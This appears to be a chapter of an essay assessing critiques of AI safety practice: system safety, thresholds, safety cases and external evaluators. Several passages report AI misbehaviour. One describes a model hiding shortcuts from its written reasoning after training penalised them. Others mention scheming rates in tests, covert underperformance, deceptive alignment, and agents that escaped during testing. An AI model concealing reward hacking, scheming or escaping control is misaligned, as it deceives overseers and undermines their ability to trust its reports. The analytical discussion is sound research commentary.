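Some critics thought the trouble began with the 2016 agenda. Raji and Dobbe compared three of its five problems with real failures in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which was based on work from 2020.

For safe exploration, they chose the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 and the Tesla that hit a truck near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, killing the Tesla's driver. News coverage had focused on what the software failed to recognize, but the National Transportation Safety Board also examined why the human backup had failed. Uber's test driver had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review its drivers' behavior and warn them, but "they rarely did so," and the board blamed an inadequate safety culture. In the Tesla crash, the board found that the driver had relied too much on the automation and that the car's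 method of checking his attention did not work well.

Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects was a contest Netflix ran to improve its film recommendations, which led to a lawsuit over the exposure of customers' private viewing records. Amodei and colleagues had described side effects as something the designer overlooks. Raji and Dobbe pointed out that a company may know about a harm and accept it because the harm falls on other people. They added that some people are harmed before a system is even used, such as the poorly paid workers who label its training data.

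To illustrate the problem of scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe described a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million. Privacy laws prevented the system from learning from patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles. As a result, its advice was often too general to help doctors. Raji and Dobbe also blamed its inability to adapt to a new cancer drug in 2018, but that cannot explain why the hospital had given up on the project by 2017.

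The cases fit the three problems only loosely. The Tesla was a finished product on an ordinary trip, not a program trying out actions to learn. Amodei and colleagues also had not claimed that their methods would replace testing or a study of how each product can fail. But in both crashes the investigators put much of the blame on things the 2016 list leaves out, such as managers, training and the design of the driver's job. Solving all five problems on the list would not necessarily have prevented a manager from ignoring the drivers' behavior.

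### Reliable parts and unsafe systems

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) turned the criticism into a general argument based on the work of Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method of hazard analysis. Using *Concrete Problems* as his example, he objected that AI safety research dealt mostly with the model itself, including its objective and data. Leveson holds that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people who use it and the organizations that run it, and that highly reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

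In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) noted that face recognition that never makes a mistake can still do great harm if a government uses it to persecute a minority. Dobbe's other example was weather forecasts, which are often wrong, yet pilots use them safely because they get new measurements during the flight and are trained for sudden changes.

Leveson defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident under a particular set of worst-case conditions. This definition is narrower than the one in *Unsolved Problems* because it directs attention to states that designers can rule out. To find these states, Dobbe recommended asking whether the controller of a process has a goal that includes the safety limits, the power to act, a way to observe the process, and an accurate model of it. He applied these questions to a Dutch scandal in which the authorities, helped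 by a risk-scoring system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud. The system had no safeguards, and its design did not account for what a false accusation would do to a family.

These questions also help with the cleaning robot that covers its camera. An analyst would ask what happens if the owner's information about the office is wrong, for any reason, and would probably recommend a second source of information that the robot can't reach. This has an advantage over a rule against covering the camera, because the analyst doesn't have to predict how the robot will cause the error. However, keeping a source of information out of reach gets harder as the system becomes more capable.

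Dobbe wrote his 2025 paper in response to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts. The survey defined safety as avoiding harmful outputs, which he thought confused safety with a model's reliability. Leveson had warned of a "curse of flexibility" in software, which has no physical limits to stop designers from making it too complicated to understand. Dobbe considered generative AI the extreme case. He concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" was an oxymoron, and that simpler, specialized models were often better where lives are at stake.

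His argument supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can certify a general-purpose model once for every use, just as nobody can certify a computer chip as safe without knowing whether it will run a toaster or an aircraft. Engineers still put general-purpose chips in aircraft after analyzing the whole aircraft. But a chatbot that millions of people can use for anything has no definite surrounding system to analyze. Buhl and colleagues accepted such an open release as the setting for a safety case, while admitting that no one could assess every possible risk individually. Dobbe would call this a reason not to release the model so widely.

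### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) made the most serious accusation, that AI companies and AI safety organizations had replaced established safety terms with vague versions and so made it easier to put unsafe systems into military use. It called this "safety revisionism." Khlaaf and Myers West both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies.

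Khlaaf and Myers West started from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of risk. Starr distinguished the amount of risk a society will tolerate from the threshold at which someone has to act. Experts can estimate how likely an accident is, but he thought that in a democracy the public and its representatives should choose the threshold. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks that people accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argued that AI companies now both measure the risk of their own products and decide how much of it everyone else should bear.

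The sample target from Buhl and colleagues shows why it matters who chooses the target. It counts only events that kill at least 1,000 people, so a model that caused an accident that killed 500 people every year would meet it. They offered the number as an illustration, in a paper limited to catastrophes, but a company that adopted it would be deciding for itself to exclude deaths in smaller accidents.

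Khlaaf and Myers West also thought the companies had the logic backward. A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets an existing threshold, but under Google DeepMind's framework the company would use a safety case to help set the threshold. Anthropic's policy called for an argument that its models were not trying to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe, but gave no probability and did not define its terms precisely enough to test the claim.

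For comparison, they described safety integrity levels, which many industries use to specify how often a protective device may fail when someone needs it. Level 1, the lowest, allows failure 1% to 10% of the time, while level 4 allows at most one failure in 10,000. A filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests to a chatbot would sit on the border between levels 1 and 2.

They argue convincingly that the public should have a say in the threshold, but their evidence does not establish that AI safety groups have weakened military standards.

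Their main American example is the Pentagon's Task Force Lima. They reported that it evaluated what generative models could do instead of following traditional safety practice, and that a new office for rapid experiments then took over. This shows that the Pentagon wanted to move fast, but not that anyone lowered a standard or that a program skipped a required hazard analysis because a company had tested its model's capabilities. MIL-STD-882E still applied, and the manual on operational tests did not yet cover generative AI.

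Khlaaf and Myers West also cited Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza. They argued that the systems were badly tested and contributed to many civilian deaths, but did not trace the decision to use them to the language of AI safety. They quoted Vice President JD Vance's remark that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" as a sign that the word had lost its connection with making things work. This remark counts against their argument, because Vance was rejecting AI safety rather than using it as cover. Peter Eckersley, who did draw on AI safety research, advised militaries in 2018 to keep machine learning out of the kill chain.

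Some AI company leaders have argued publicly that the United States must keep its lead over China, and their companies sell models to the military. A buyer who hears that a model has a "safety case" may assume that it meets the standard the term implies in defense. Showing that this has weakened a safety threshold would require finding a program that accepted a laboratory's document in place of the analysis its own rules required.

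### Do the old thresholds fit?

One reply is that thresholds from other industries do not suit a general-purpose model. Safety integrity levels are based on the assumption that a device fails at random, but people who misuse a chatbot try again when a request is blocked. If a filter misses one dangerous request in 100 and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The filter's failure rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk without an estimate of how many people will try, how hard they will try, and what they could do with the answer. Goemans and colleagues had used a qualitative threshold for a similar reason. They thought that putting a number on their test results would imply a precision that nobody could achieve.

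Engineers have also conceded, in DO-178C and in the Pentagon's system safety standard, that they cannot reliably calculate the probability that software will fail. So the lack of a number does not by itself put AI companies outside normal practice. But aviation has rules that set in advance how much work each grade of software requires, and a regulator that can reject the result. AI companies could copy both without being able to calculate the probability of a catastrophe.

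Feakins and colleagues thought the levels that AI companies already use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards could be a starting point. They suggested that standards bodies define such levels for the whole industry, as carmakers have done, though they acknowledged long-standing doubts about integrity levels. They also discussed a problem that the Pentagon's risk matrix was not built for. If a model has any chance of ending human civilization, the severity seems infinite, and multiplying it by a small probability still gives infinity. They pointed to the British rule that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable," which lets an owner stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This avoids calculating with an infinite severity, but someone still has to decide how much preventing such a catastrophe is worth.

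### Safety engineers write their own

The other reply to the charge of revisionism is that assurance specialists are also working on safety cases for frontier AI. In 2025 Ibrahim Habli of the University of York and six co-authors published *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded). Two of the co-authors, Richard Hawkins and Colin Paterson, had led the AMLAS guidance for machine learning components. The paper extended York's approach from those components to whole systems, including ones built on frontier models. Khlaaf and Myers West thought it improved on earlier general arguments but complained that, like them, it lacked concrete thresholds.

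Habli then joined Feakins and Morgan, a law professor, in a detailed critique of the AI researchers' work, objecting most strongly to its emphasis on the moment of release. They wrote that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in testing. Most AI safety cases were instead arguments that a finished model had shown no dangerous behavior. Buhl and colleagues had called a safety case a "living document" that developers should begin during development, but researchers seldom followed this up later.

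A training run at Google illustrates why the earlier stages matter. In October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google described how a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A reviewer who read the finished model's reasoning without knowing what had happened in training might have concluded that the training had worked.

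Feakins and colleagues also warned of "paper safety," the fault the Nimrod inquiry had found. They noted that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had criticized safety cases for their effect on people's thinking and wanted developers to focus on collecting evidence. They agreed with much of this, but thought he was describing a badly made safety case, since making a good one involves collecting evidence about risks from the start of a project.

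Their own sketch used Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a goal into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. The top goal was that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazardous events under it were the model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which the model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each event they asked for controls during development, at release and afterward.

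To keep a model from helping with weapons, a developer would first look at the training data, which is too large to clear of every dangerous fact. The developer would then train the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, and add safeguards for those it still answers. Training on feedback can also make a model flatter its users, and the official responsible for the risk has to either record and accept that side effect or pay for more work.

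This clearly improves the tracking of risks, because it makes someone responsible for each one that remains. But the sketch depends on the same evidence as the arguments that Feakins and colleagues criticize. For deception, they cited work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, that cut the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. Taken at face value, that is a little more than a tenfold reduction, which in a protective device would qualify only for the lowest integrity level. Applying that figure outside tests also requires assuming that the model behaves the same way there.

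### Who checks the developers in 2026

AI developers generally publish safety frameworks, test results and "system cards" that describe a model's risks and safeguards, rather than documents that an aircraft certifier would recognize as a complete safety case. Feakins and colleagues regarded much of this material as implicit safety argument whose reasoning readers had to reconstruct. The reports can be frank. OpenAI's account of covert underperformance and Google's account of its training error revealed faults that outsiders would have struggled to find, but each company decides what to investigate and release.

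Two companies changed this somewhat in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic (October 2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

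In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, and two groups that study the inner workings of models, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

This kind of access answers part of the engineers' criticism. Someone inside the company can see how it trained a model, whereas an evaluator who receives the finished product has to infer it. The right to publish also gives readers an account that the company did not write. The redactions and limits on scope are a weakness if they exclude the facts that most affect the conclusion, and readers may be unable to tell whether they do.

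Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, which overstates their independence. Bank examiners work for a government agency, and the law entitles them to enter the bank and lets the agency order changes. METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them, and they can criticize a release but not stop it.

Outside assessors also depend on employees speaking to them openly. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust." One was Tomek Korbak, who had co-written the cyberattack template while at the UK institute. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and reports its claim that the three had broken rules on sensitive information. The three disputed this. Korbak reported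 being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The public accounts do not settle who is right. The three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The European Union has created something closer to a regulator. The Next Web reported that since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In December, Reuters reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers the testing in which the agents escaped.
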